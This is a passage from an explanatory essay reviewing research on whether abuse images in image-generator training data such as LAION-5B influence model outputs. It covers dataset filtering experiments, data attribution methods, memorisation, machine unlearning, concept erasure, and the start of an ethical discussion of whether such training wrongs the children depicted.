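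The threshold applies more naturally to a particular child's face. If each of the 1,008 confirmed entries shows one child, at most five children could appear in 200 entries each, so a model is unlikely to have learned to imitate most of the children in those entries through ordinary training. The threshold is less useful for judging whether a model can reproduce a single picture that occurs many times, since the researchers distinguish such memorisation from imitation.

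### Removing pictures of children from training

Creţu and colleagues came closer to a counterfactual test, though their purpose was to evaluate concept filtering, a safeguard that removes every image of a chosen concept from the data before training. They argue that because a model can combine concepts it learned separately, a filter against CSAM has to remove images of children, sexually explicit images, or both, as well as the abuse images themselves. They chose to remove images of children because sexually explicit conduct is harder to define. Child-safety organisations had already recommended keeping pictures of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content, but nobody had tested whether this would work.

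Filtering can remove an ability from a model if it goes far enough. The developers of one earlier generator left all pictures of people out of its training data, and they could not then get the model to draw a person. But a generator that cannot draw people is of little use for most purposes, so Creţu and colleagues looked for a narrower filter.

The researchers first found that no automatic detector could find every child. They tested more than 20 on pictures labelled by hand. In a sample of pictures of people, the best detector, which used both the picture and its caption, found 93.9 per cent of the pictures of children but also wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without a child. When the researchers ran it on the whole collection of 2.3 million pictures, it removed 27 per cent of them, and by their figures roughly three-quarters of what it removed showed no child. At least 9,800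 pictures of children stayed in. In a second collection of 34 million pictures, more than 500,000 pictures of children stayed in.

For each collection, the researchers then trained two models from scratch, one on all the pictures and one on the filtered set. Both models started from the same weights and trained on their data in the same order with the same random noise, so any difference between them should come from the filter. As is usual, the researchers used a ready-made text encoder, which the filter did not affect.

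They could not test the models on abuse imagery, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Like the unlawful concept, it combines a child with something that changes the child's appearance. Human raters judged whether each generated picture showed such a child. The researchers then calculated how many attempts a user would need for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If one attempt succeeds with probability *r*, that number is the smallest *n* for which

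1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

For the models trained on filtered data, *n* was at most 12, which corresponds to a success rate of about 23 per cent. In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a summary from the research centre where Creţu works, Koltermann (2026) puts the difference from the unfiltered models at up to about ten attempts. The raters also judged the children in the filtered models' pictures to be at least six years older on average. Training on pictures of children clearly contributed to the models' ability, but removing about nine in ten of those pictures did not eliminate it.

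Filtering the larger collection gave less protection than filtering the smaller one, with *n* at most 9 instead of 12. Creţu and colleagues expect the protection to shrink further in commercial models, because the same filter leaves more pictures of children in a larger collection.

These results apply to models used without further training. If a company keeps a model's weights private, most users can only use it that way, and the researchers conclude that filtering gives limited protection. If the company releases the weights, anyone can train the model further. Further training on ordinary pictures of children removed almost all of the filter's effect, so the researchers conclude that filtering does not protect open models at all.

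The researchers also tested whether a perfect filter would do better, using a cartoon character that first appeared after developers had gathered an existing model's training data. The model could not draw the character however they described it. After further training on pictures of the character, it could draw the character and could also add glasses. The original model therefore needed pictures of the character, but once someone supplied them, it could combine the character with other concepts.

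Filtering also made the models less general. Models trained on the larger collection, which consisted of pictures with faces, had more trouble generating playgrounds after filtering, probably because most of the playground pictures included children. The mothers they generated looked older, and some pictures of women looked more like paintings than photographs. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others. Standard measures of image quality mostly did not reflect the changes because they average over many subjects.

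### How far the glasses can stand in for abuse imagery

The detection results do not depend on the stand-in, because the detectors looked for children and missed some, which would matter equally for a filter against CSAM. The conclusion about open models is also fairly secure, because it rests on a general fact about further training that the researchers confirmed with both children and a cartoon character.

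The number of attempts is much harder to apply to CSAM. Glasses are common in pictures of people of all ages, so putting them on a child may be one of the easier combinations, closer to colouring a shape than to arranging several objects. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than their stand-in and that a model's abilities may differ between the two. Their test images also had to show faces, and the raters did not always agree on whether a picture showed a child. If the unlawful combination is harder, the filter might work better than the experiment suggests, and abuse images in the data might contribute more to a model's ability to produce new ones.

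The study also did not test removing abuse images alone. It removed most pictures of children, a far more drastic step. Since removing about nine in ten pictures of children did not disable a model, it would be surprising if removing one picture in millions did. But this inference assumes that a model learns nothing from abuse images that it could not learn from other pictures, and the study could not test that assumption with its stand-in. Creţu told Koltermann that researchers need better stand-ins that reflect what offenders want from a model while keeping the research lawful.

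Together, the experiments make it unlikely that models trained on LAION-5B needed its abuse images for their abilities, though Thiel's more modest claim that the images had some influence remains plausible. These conclusions don't cover what people do with a model after its release. Thorn thinks cleaner initial training data would probably have had limited effect on Stable Diffusion's misuse unless the people who trained the model further had taken the same care. Thorn also reports that some offenders further train models on real abuse images, and in those cases the models' output depends directly on those images.

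## Whether a generated image can be traced to training images

Even if a model could have made a kind of picture without any abuse images in its training data, it might still have made one particular picture partly because of them. This is output dependence. If supporters of the training-data argument could establish it, they could link one generated image to one photograph, and so to one child.

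Researchers call the attempt to trace outputs in this way data attribution. Its basic quantity is the influence of a training item *x* on an output. If *D* is the whole training collection and *f* is a number that describes the output, then:

influence of x = f(model trained on D) − f(model trained on D without x)

*Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference, apart from its sign, the leave-one-out effect. *f* can be the probability that the model produces the picture, or a measure of how well the model predicts noise added to the picture. Researchers also often generate the picture again from the same starting noise and measure how much the new version differs from the old one.

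The influence of a group *G* of training items has the same form:

influence of G = f(model trained on D) − f(model trained on D without G)

It would be natural to expect a group's influence to equal the sum of its members' influences, but often it does not.

### Three interchangeable photographs

Suppose a collection contains three almost identical photographs, A, B and C, of one lighthouse, and no other picture of it. Suppose also that a model can draw the lighthouse if it has trained on at least one of the three. Let *f* be 1 if the model can draw it and 0 if it cannot.

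| Training data | f | Influence of the missing photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | none missing |
| Without A | 1 | 0 |
| Without A and B | 1 | 0 |
| Without A, B and C | 0 | 1 |

B and C also each have an influence of 0, for the same reason as A. The three influences add up to 0, while the group has an influence of 1. The lighthouse is overdetermined, meaning that it has several sufficient causes and removing any one of them changes nothing. Philosophers disagree about how much responsibility each such cause bears.

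The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit by adding the photographs to the data in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes when it is added. Only the first photograph added makes a difference, and each of the three comes first in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit. This does not mean that a third of the lighthouse would have been missing without A.

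### Why researchers avoid retraining

Retraining a model without certain images is the reference method because it produces the model that would have existed without them, but it requires a new model for every image or group tested. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) needed about 208 hours to do this for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. For a model the size of Stable Diffusion, repeated retraining costs too much even for well-funded research groups.

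Even retraining does not give an exact answer, because two models trained on the same data can behave differently due to random choices during training, such as the order of the pictures (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024, *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*). Researchers therefore average results from several retrained models when they have the resources.

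Influence functions are the classic shortcut. Researchers estimate what would happen if *x* counted very slightly less in training, and extend that estimate to removing *x* altogether. If *f* rises as the model's error on the generated picture falls, the estimate is:

influence of x ≈ (1/N) × g(output) · H⁻¹ · g(x)

*N* is the number of training items, *g(x)* is the gradient of the model's error on *x*, and *g(output)* is the gradient of its error on the generated picture. *H* is a table of numbers that describes how the error curves as the weights change together. Leaving *H* aside, the estimate is large when the two gradients point the same way, which means that changes to the weights that reduce the error on *x* also reduce it on the output. For the 860 million weights of the early Stable Diffusion versions, *H* would have more than 700 quadrillion entries, so researchers must approximate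 it. Because of the factor 1/*N*, one picture tends to matter less as the collection grows.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that their method identifies training images whose removal matters, but predicts the size of the change poorly. It often predicted that removing a group of images would reduce the model's error on a generated picture, but removal mostly increased it. They think the method needs more work before anyone relies on its estimates in, for example, a copyright dispute.

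Attribution by unlearning traces a generated image by changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) make a model unlearn the generated image and then measure which training images it has become worse at reconstructing. This took more than two hours per generated image with 100,000 training images. They then trained a search tool to imitate the resulting ranking in under 20 milliseconds. The tool gives only the order of the training images, not how strong their influence is or whether it comes from a few images or many. A victim would need that information, because some image always ranks first, even when none had much influence.

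A third approach designs the model so that developers can test what it would generate without a given training source. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, trained ensembles of 22 or 24 small models, each on about half of the data, and averaged their predictions. They used each source to train a different combination of models, so switching off that combination removes the source's influence without entirely removing any other source's. They compared this with full retraining on 384 small images, which meant training 385 models, and the two methods gave similar results. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) describes another design that lets a developer remove a source exactly.

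Reliability is now a bigger obstacle than speed to tracing a generated image to its training images. The method in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) traces an image in milliseconds, faster than the model can generate it. But *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) reports that current approaches "lack reliability and robustness" and that this keeps people from using them in practice.

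### Resemblance and influence

A resemblance between a generated image and a training image doesn't prove that the training image influenced it. Dai and Gifford tested whether the two go together. When they trained on a few hundred images, the images that influenced an output most tended to look like it. When they trained on 8,192 handwritten digits, they found training digits very close to a generated one, but removing the closest made no visible difference to the output. A large collection usually holds other images that can have the same effect, as in the lighthouse example.

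Training images can also influence an output that looks quite different from them overall. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then used it to generate red triangles, which were not in the training data. Their method traced shape and colour separately, and for each feature, the top-ranked training image matched in about 91 per cent of cases. Their scoring counts any image with the right feature as correct, so it does not test whether removing that image would have changed the output.

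If a model produces a wholly synthetic abuse image by composition, the same reasoning suggests that most of its traceable sources would be ordinary pictures of children and pictures of adults. An abuse photograph might be among them, but resemblance alone would not show that.

### Models trained on different pictures

*Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023) provides striking evidence against output dependence. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues divided a collection of celebrity faces into two sets with no overlap, trained a model on each, and started both models from the same random noise. They repeated this with sets ranging from 1 to 100,000 faces.

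When two models were each trained on a separate set of up to 100 faces, they produced near copies of their own training pictures. With 1,000 faces each, the outputs still resembled particular training pictures but were distorted. With 100,000 each, the two models generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble the closest pictures in either set. No single photograph in the first set could have been necessary for such a face, because the second model produced almost the same one without training on any of those photographs.

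Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the agreement from pure noise, but found that the models differed in the finest details. They tested this by starting the models from real photographs with only a little noise added and comparing the directions in which each model predicted the picture should change. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two directions were identical. At the lowest noise level the similarity was only 0.55, even with 100,000 faces in each set.

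In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) explain why models trained on different halves of a collection agree. Two random halves have nearly the same average picture and nearly the same pattern of variation around it, and these shared statistics already predict much of what the models draw. In the simplified model they analyse, disagreement shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training pictures, and is greater for fine details and for pictures far from the average. When they split the data so that the halves had different overall statistics, the two models agreed much less.

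That last result limits what we can infer about abuse images from the face experiment. A random half of a face collection still contains plenty of faces, so the experiment shows that any one face can be replaced by others like it. Removing every abuse image would remove a whole kind of picture. But the confirmed abuse images are such a tiny share of LAION-5B that removing them would hardly shift the overall statistics, so most outputs should barely change. Outputs close to the missing kind might change more, but none of these experiments tested that.

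### What happens when researchers remove images

Dai and Gifford removed the sources in a training set one at a time and measured how much each removal changed a given output. They call the largest such change the counterfactual radius. Across 23 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the average radius fell as the training set grew. They predict from this trend that with 100 million images, the changes would be too small for a person to notice.

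If the radius is zero, nobody can attribute the picture to any single source, because for each source, a version of the model that didn't use it drew exactly the same picture. Dai and Gifford found only 14 such pictures among 3,731, about four in a thousand, from a model that draws handwritten digits in pure black and white. Each source was a random group of about 316 digits, so these pictures stayed identical even when a whole group was removed. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that they removed only one source at a time, not several together. A picture that can't be attributed to any single source can still depend heavily on its sources as a group, as the lighthouse does.

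Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed far more, leaving out a random half of the training images. They found that with enough training data, the probability of generating a given picture barely changed whichever half they left out. But this is a mild test, because removing a random half almost always leaves similar pictures behind.

Choosing which images to remove makes a bigger difference. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 60 generated pictures. For each one, they removed the 1,000 training images that their method ranked as most influential, retrained the model and generated the picture again from the same noise. The pictures changed, some of them severely, and they changed more than when the team removed the 1,000 images picked by a general similarity measure. But one of the two training collections held only 5,000 images, so removing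 1,000 discarded a fifth of the data. A fifth of LAION-5B would be more than a billion images.

Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues removed a smaller share of a collection of 100,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the most influential training images, retrained the model, and scored how similar the new version was to the original, with 1 meaning the same content. They did the same after removing images at random.

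| Images removed | Similarity after random removal | Similarity after removing the most influential |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| 1,000 | 0.785 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.785 | 0.580 |

Removing influential images clearly changes the generated image, and removing more of them changes it more. Removing random images also changes it, but the scores fall well short of 1 by the same amount whether 500 or 4,000 images are removed, so most of that change probably comes from retraining and not from the missing images. Claiming that a picture "would have been different" without a certain photograph therefore proves little, since retraining alone would also have made it different. Showing dependence requires a change larger than this background level.

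### Tracing a picture to a group

Removing one training image often changes nothing, so it may be better to ask how much a group of images influenced a generated picture. Murata and colleagues estimate this by making a trained model unlearn each group in turn, then comparing how well the original and altered models account for the picture. They don't just add up scores for single images, because the effects of images in a group interact through the model's shared weights.

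On CIFAR-10 the method took about two hours, against 208 for retraining. Across 2,048 generated pictures, it identified the same class as most influential as retraining did 72.7 per cent of the time. Picking the class with the most similar-looking images agreed with retraining 66.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested 16 artistic styles in a version of Stable Diffusion that they had trained further on paintings. Their method agreed with retraining in 45.6 per cent of those cases, compared with 33.8 per cent for similarity. Guessing would have agreed in about 6 per cent, so the method does much better than chance, but it still picks a different style from retraining more often than not.

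The style test also measured only the effect of the further training. Murata and colleagues did not remove any style from the data behind the original Stable Diffusion, which would have meant training that model again from the start. A top-ranked group may also have little influence. In principle, someone could treat all the abuse images in a training collection as one group and estimate its influence. But the researchers tested classes and styles with many examples each, not a group that makes up as small a share of the data as the confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B.

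All these collections are much smaller than commercial ones. The largest has 162,770 pictures, about 36,000 times fewer than LAION-5B, and the CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide. The trends suggest that single images matter even less at commercial scale, but that is an extrapolation. Large collections also contain many copies of the same picture, and most of the experiments on influence did not examine such duplicates.

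### Memorised pictures and repeated copies

*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) defines memorisation as a model's tendency to reproduce its training images or near-identical versions of them. Such a reproduction is the clearest case of output dependence, because no other training image could easily have led to it. Early studies found that Stable Diffusion memorised some of its training images. According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026), version 2.1 makes far fewer exact copies because of a change in how it handles the encoded text.

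A model is more likely to memorise an image that is repeated in its training data, because each copy pushes the weights the same way. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) notes that large image collections often contain unremoved duplicates. A model can memorise those duplicates while still producing new pictures from the rest of its data. The models in Kadkhodaie's experiment agreed after training on faces that the researchers had filtered for duplicates, so that result does not apply to images that appear many times in a collection.

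In *From Modes to Memories*, López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026) trained a model on the CIFAR-10 image dataset after repeating 64 of its images between 2 and 800 times each. The copies made up roughly a fifth of the training data. Of 50,000 images the model then generated, 16,605, or about a third, were copies of the 64 repeated images.

They also planted images in a smaller collection of 10,000 pictures, repeating each up to 32 times, and generated 100,000 pictures. No planted image appeared unless the data contained about eight copies of it. The Stanford audit of LAION-5B found some abuse images listed up to eight times, but the match is a coincidence, and eight copies are a far larger share of 10,000 pictures than of billions. However, López Amado and colleagues show that in a model that responds to text, a caption can have much the same effect as extra copies, because it gives more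 weight to its picture. The threshold for memorisation in Stable Diffusion could therefore be higher or lower than in small collections without captions.

A model can retain a detectable trace of a training image, especially an unusual one, even if it never produces that image. López Amado and colleagues tested for this by measuring how much noise they could use in repeated denoising before the model stopped returning to a given picture. Among planted images that never appeared in the 100,000 outputs, the test flagged 22 to 26 per cent of the ordinary photographs and 88 per cent of the coloured handwritten digits, which look nothing like the rest of the collection. Its false alarm rate was 5 per cent.

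Duplicates matter most for victims whose images have circulated for years, because a photograph carried by more websites is likely to appear more often in a collection scraped from the web. Thiel warns that repeated copies reinforce images of specific victims, and experiments provide good support for this as a general mechanism. Researchers have not shown that a model memorised any particular abuse image in LAION-5B.

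### One generated image and one victim

A generated picture that reproduces a photograph of a real child's abuse depends on that photograph or copies of it, and the child has a strong claim to be its victim. But because the picture shows a real child, it is not wholly synthetic, and the harm to that child can be explained without the training-data argument. The strongest evidence from memorisation, in which a model reproduces its training images, therefore concerns pictures outside the dispute over wholly synthetic images.

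López Amado and colleagues distinguish images that Stable Diffusion reproduces in full from others that it reproduces only in part. Partial copying is a narrow middle case, in which a generated picture might keep the background of an abuse photograph but show a child who does not exist. The picture would then depend on one real photograph without depicting its victim, though an investigator would have to establish this for each picture.

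For any other wholly synthetic image from a model trained on billions of pictures, the experiments make it unlikely that one abuse photograph made a noticeable difference. A model retrained without that photograph would probably produce the same kind of picture, with changes no larger than those from an ordinary retraining. No current method can reliably identify a child whose photograph was responsible. The abuse photographs together may have had more influence than any one of them, so a claim on behalf of all the children in them is harder to rule out than a claim on behalf of one.

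These experiments used small image collections, so they are a poor guide to commercial models but a better guide to a model that someone has trained further on a small set of abuse images. When models had only a few hundred training images, their outputs often copied or closely resembled particular ones, and researchers could trace the influence of single images far more easily. Even with such a model, tracing a picture requires the model and a list of its training images, and the person who trained it is unlikely to hand over either.

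## Whether the influence of abuse images can be removed from a model

Even if nobody can trace one generated picture to one child, a developer could try to free the whole model from the abuse images in its training data. "Removing" them can mean any of four things:

- deleting the files
- retraining the model from scratch without them
- approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never trained on them
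- suppression, which makes the model, or the service around it, less likely to produce abuse imagery

People who ask for removal also want different things, and no single action achieves all of them. A survivor may demand that the company stop holding the pictures, or that the pictures stop influencing the model. A child-protection body may care most that the model cannot produce new abuse imagery.

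| Action | Company holds no abuse images | Images have no influence | Model cannot produce new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the files | Yes, for the images it found | No | No |
| Retraining without them | Only if it also deletes the files | Yes, for the images it found | No, if the model can combine other concepts |
| Approximate unlearning | No | Roughly | No, for the same reason |
| Suppression | No | No | Less likely, but still possible |

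Deleting abuse images from a dataset does not change the weights of a model already trained on them. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that nobody can find one photograph's entry among the weights and erase it, as they could in a database. They also argue that blocking certain outputs is no substitute for removing data, since it may not satisfy people who object that a developer used their data without consent. For CSAM in training data, they think removal may be necessary but would not be sufficient.

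### Retraining and exact unlearning

Retraining from scratch without the images is the reference method for removing their influence, as it is for attribution. Exact unlearning is any procedure that guarantees the same result with less computation. Random choices make every training run differ, so *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines exact unlearning by probabilities. Training on an item and then unlearning it must be exactly as likely to produce each possible model as training without the item.

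Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual looser version. For every set *R* of possible models:

P(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in R) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, any outcome is at most about 10.5 per cent more likely under one procedure than under the other.

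This standard applies to the procedure, so nobody can tell from one finished model whether it was met. Bourtoule and colleagues note that models trained on different data can have the same weights. A survivor who wants proof that a company removed the influence of her picture would need reliable records of how the company trained the model.

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the retraining needed for exact unlearning by limiting how much of the system each item can affect. Suppose a developer has a million pictures. It divides them into 20 groups of 50,000, called shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the 20 models' predictions. To remove one picture, it retrains only the model for that picture's shard, which is 5 per cent of the work. The developer can reduce the work further by training on each shard in slices and saving the weights before adding each slice. It can then restart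 from the last weights saved before the unwanted picture was added.

The amount of retraining avoided shrinks quickly as the number of unwanted pictures grows. If *k* of them are spread at random among the 20 shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ).

| Pictures to remove | Shards to retrain | Share of the full work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 6.7 | 34% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
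| 1,008 | 20 | 100% |

Bourtoule and colleagues tested their method with the training data split into 20 shards of 50 slices each. Removing 8 items from a simple dataset was 4.63 times faster than full retraining. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, removing 39 items was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on other data cut that loss to about 2 points. The researchers found that sharding saves time only while the number of removals is less than three times the number of shards.

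By that rule, a developer would need more than 336 shards to save any time when removing the 1,008 confirmed entries in LAION-5B, and each model would then learn from less data. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting the items most likely to need removal in the same shards. A developer could have used LAION's pornography ratings to do this, since most of the matches had high ratings, but leaving out the highly rated pictures would have been easier.

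Retraining and sharding remove only the images that somebody has identified. If an audit misses an abuse image, the retrained model learns from it again.

### One component for each source

In November 2026, Murata and other researchers applied a similar principle to image generators in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*. They start from a ready-made base model and never change its weights. For each source of data, such as one artist's portfolio, they train a small add-on using that source alone. To draw a picture, the program combines them:

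weights used = base weights + sum over all sources of (source's share × source's add-on)

A fixed rule sets each source's share according to how well the source fits the user's request. In a simplified form of the rule, a source's share is its relevance divided by the sum of all the relevances plus a constant. If the constant is 1 and sources A and B have relevances of 3 and 1, A's share is 3/5 and B's is 1/5. If the developer deletes everything it built from A, B's share becomes 1/2. A developer who had never held A's data would have trained the same add-on for B and calculated the same share, so the two models are identical.

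The match fails if any part of the system learns from all the sources together. When the researchers set the shares with a selector trained on every source, the selector kept the influence of the source they had removed.

They tested the design on four invented artists and five invented characters. For each of seven versions of the rule, they removed sources 72 times, and every time the result was bit-for-bit identical to a model assembled separately from the remaining components. The best version drew the requested character in a suitable style in 64 per cent of pictures, compared with 21 per cent for a single add-on trained on all the sources together.

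The method cannot split up a model that has already trained on everything together, and its guarantee does not cover the data behind the base model. For the first versions of Stable Diffusion, that data would have included the abuse images. A developer who built a model from separate sources could discard everything from one website without knowing which of its pictures showed abuse. But the researchers found that when two sources held nearly the same pictures, removing either one changed little. If an abuse photograph had spread to several websites, the developer would have to discard the data from all of them.

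### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning continues to train the finished model, but with a different goal. Murata and colleagues describe the usual form of what the program tries to minimise:

total error = forgetting error + λ × preservation error

The forgetting error is high while the model still behaves as if it had trained on the unwanted data. In their version, the preservation error is high if the model's predictions on the remaining data drift from the original model's. The number λ sets the balance between the two errors. They use this method only to estimate influence and caution that it is not a certified way to delete data.

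*ReTrack* (2025) describes a method for removing the influence of individual pictures. Further training redirects the model so that, as it removes noise, it moves towards the most similar pictures left in the data instead of the unwanted one. Because these are close to the original target, the model needs only a small correction. If the audit missed some abuse images, however, those might be the most similar pictures left, and the training could steer the model towards them.

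Methods like this also need the images whose influence they are meant to remove. A developer that has deleted its abuse images can retrain without them, but it cannot use them to steer an existing model away from such material. The demand that a company stop holding the images therefore conflicts with the cheapest way of reducing their influence.

A model can seem to have unlearned something when researchers look only at its answers. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tested several methods for making image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, unlearn one category. They also trained 10 new classifiers without that category and measured how similarly the unlearned and new classifiers processed the removed pictures internally. A score of 1 would mean the closest possible match.

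| Classifier | Accuracy on the removed category | Internal similarity to retrained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 98.65% | 0.580 |
| Another retrained classifier | 0% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB method | 0% | 0.517 |
| Amnesiac method | 0% | 0.087 |
| SSD method | 0% | 0.603 |
| POUR-D method | 0.02% | 0.630 |

None of the four unlearning methods in the table comes close to the 0.800 of a classifier trained without the category, although all four look successful by accuracy. SCRUB and Amnesiac made the classifier less like a retrained one.

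*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that answer questions. Of 170 unlearned models that still worked properly, 132 moved closer to the scores of a model retrained without the data, but 159 moved further from it internally. The retrained model could still answer 77 to 85 per cent of the questions it was supposed to be unable to answer, because it could work out some of the answers from the remaining data. A method that pushes the score far below that level is not imitating the retrained model.

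### Concept erasure

Concept erasure targets a subject, such as a celebrity or an artistic style, rather than specific training pictures. Most methods change the weights that connect words to pictures, so that the model treats a request for the subject as if it named nothing in particular. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrities in 4.3 seconds on one graphics processor.

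Researchers usually measure the success of erasure by generating pictures and counting how many still show the subject. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), ordinary requests produced the subject in 96.1 per cent of pictures before erasure and in 15.0 to 26.5 per cent after it, depending on the method.

Completely erasing a concept can ruin the rest of the model, so researchers check both how thoroughly the concept is erased and how well the model's pictures match other requests. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports both measures for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

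| Version | Subject missing from picture | Match with other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.17% | 25.75 |
| CeFlune | 96.83% | 24.57 |
| STEREO | 96.33% | 24.74 |
| SAeUron | 100% | 14.07 |

Of these methods, only SAeUron removed the subject every time, but it also reduced how well the model's pictures matched other requests by almost half. CeFlune and STEREO preserved most of the model's general ability, but the subject still appeared in three or four of every 100 pictures. That rate might be acceptable for a cartoon character, but not for abuse imagery on a service that handles millions of requests.

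Erasing one subject from a model also damages its images of related subjects. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found that existing methods do not fully preserve the quality of subjects they were not meant to touch. *EMMA* (2025), which tested five methods with 13 measures, found that models often failed to draw things that only looked like the erased subject. Some methods also worsened the models' gender and ethnic biases.

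Subjects erased from a model can often return. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasure methods on four kinds of subject and found that this can happen even when nobody is trying to bring the subject back, though some methods prevented it much better than others.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocks certain pictures. Bogen and colleagues point out that such a filter probably has to learn what the unwanted subject looks like. Developers might therefore need to train a filter against abuse imagery on abuse images, and a survivor who objects to any use of her pictures could oppose that too.

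### Removing the images does not remove the ability

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different tasks. They use "untraining" for reversing the effect of training on particular examples, and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole concept that the examples represent. If a developer trains a model on many circles and a few stars, then untrains two of the circles and one star, the model can still recognise the two circles because many others remain, but it may no longer recognise the star.

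The difference matters when a developer has found only some of the unwanted data. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods built for untraining failed badly because they were given only part of the corrupted training data. Developers would have the same problem with LAION-5B, since the audits probably missed some of its abuse images.

But even a developer who found every abuse image might not remove the ability to produce new ones:

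1. A model may be able to produce abuse imagery by composition, without training on any abuse images.
2. Perfect unlearning gives the model that would have existed without the abuse images.
3. That model may therefore still be able to produce abuse imagery.

This follows even from the broader definition that Triantafillou and colleagues propose, because they too compare the result with a model retrained without any example of the concept. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) goes further and makes it a goal that the model can still draw what a removed picture's caption describes, as long as the remaining data support it. That is sensible for a picture of a lighthouse, but for an abuse image it would count the model's remaining ability to produce such images as a success.

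Bogen and colleagues give a real example of an ability that remains when certain images are left out of the training data. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures under Creative Commons licences, so its data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw him because the data include people's own photographs, for example from Disney World.

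The argument depends on its first step, which rests on experiments with harmless stand-ins. If abuse images contribute more than those experiments suggest, removing them would reduce the risk somewhat. Removing the model's ability to generate such images would require concept filtering, which gave only limited protection when Creţu and colleagues tested it.

### What unlearning can show about dependence

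Successfully erasing a concept from a model does not show that the model depended on particular pictures to learn it. If a developer suppresses a celebrity's face, the model stops drawing it whether it learned the face from one source or many. A failed erasure also doesn't show that the pictures were unnecessary, because the erasure method may be weak.

Comparing a model with one retrained without certain data shows more about whether it needed that data. The question-answering models that kept 77 to 85 per cent of their answers clearly did not need the removed data for most of them. But Bogen and colleagues warn against using such comparisons to infer what caused a particular output. Copies or adaptations of a removed work may remain in the training data, so the retrained model may still have learned from it. The output may also have changed because of the retraining itself, not because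 the work was missing.

Triantafillou and colleagues say that if the examples had little effect on a model, untraining should leave it as it is. A survivor whose picture had little influence could therefore have that influence removed and the model could still behave as before.

Many pictures together can have a large influence on a model even if each has little influence alone. Differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise, ensures that any one item can change the odds of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Triantafillou and colleagues note that for *k* items the limit rises to e^(kε). If ε is 0.01, one picture can change the odds by at most about 1 per cent, but 1,008 pictures could change them by a factor of up to about 24,000, a limit too loose to be useful in practice. The true joint influence could still be tiny, but the guarantee for single pictures does not establish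 that.

The direct test of the abuse images' combined influence, comparing models trained with and without them, would break the law. Researchers would have to possess the images to train on them, make both models produce abuse imagery, and have someone look at the output to count the results. Possessing or producing such material is a crime in most countries, whatever the purpose. Using a model that a company had already trained on abuse images would avoid collecting them again, but researchers would still have to generate new ones. The same laws prevent researchers from checking how closely any harmless substitute matches the real thing.

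## Whether using an abuse image for training wrongs the child in it

No audit or experiment can settle whether training a model on an abuse photograph wrongs the child in it. To wrong someone is to violate a claim she has against you, such as a claim that you keep a promise to her or stay out of her house. Some philosophers think you can wrong someone without harming her.

If training on the photograph wrongs the child, it does so regardless of what the model later produces. If a company trained a generator on the photograph and destroyed the generator before anyone used it, any complaint the child had about the training would still apply.

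### Abuse, circulation and use

An abuser wrongs a child by abusing her, and people who copy, keep, trade or view a photograph of the abuse wrong her again. A developer who uses the photograph as material for a product may also wrong her.

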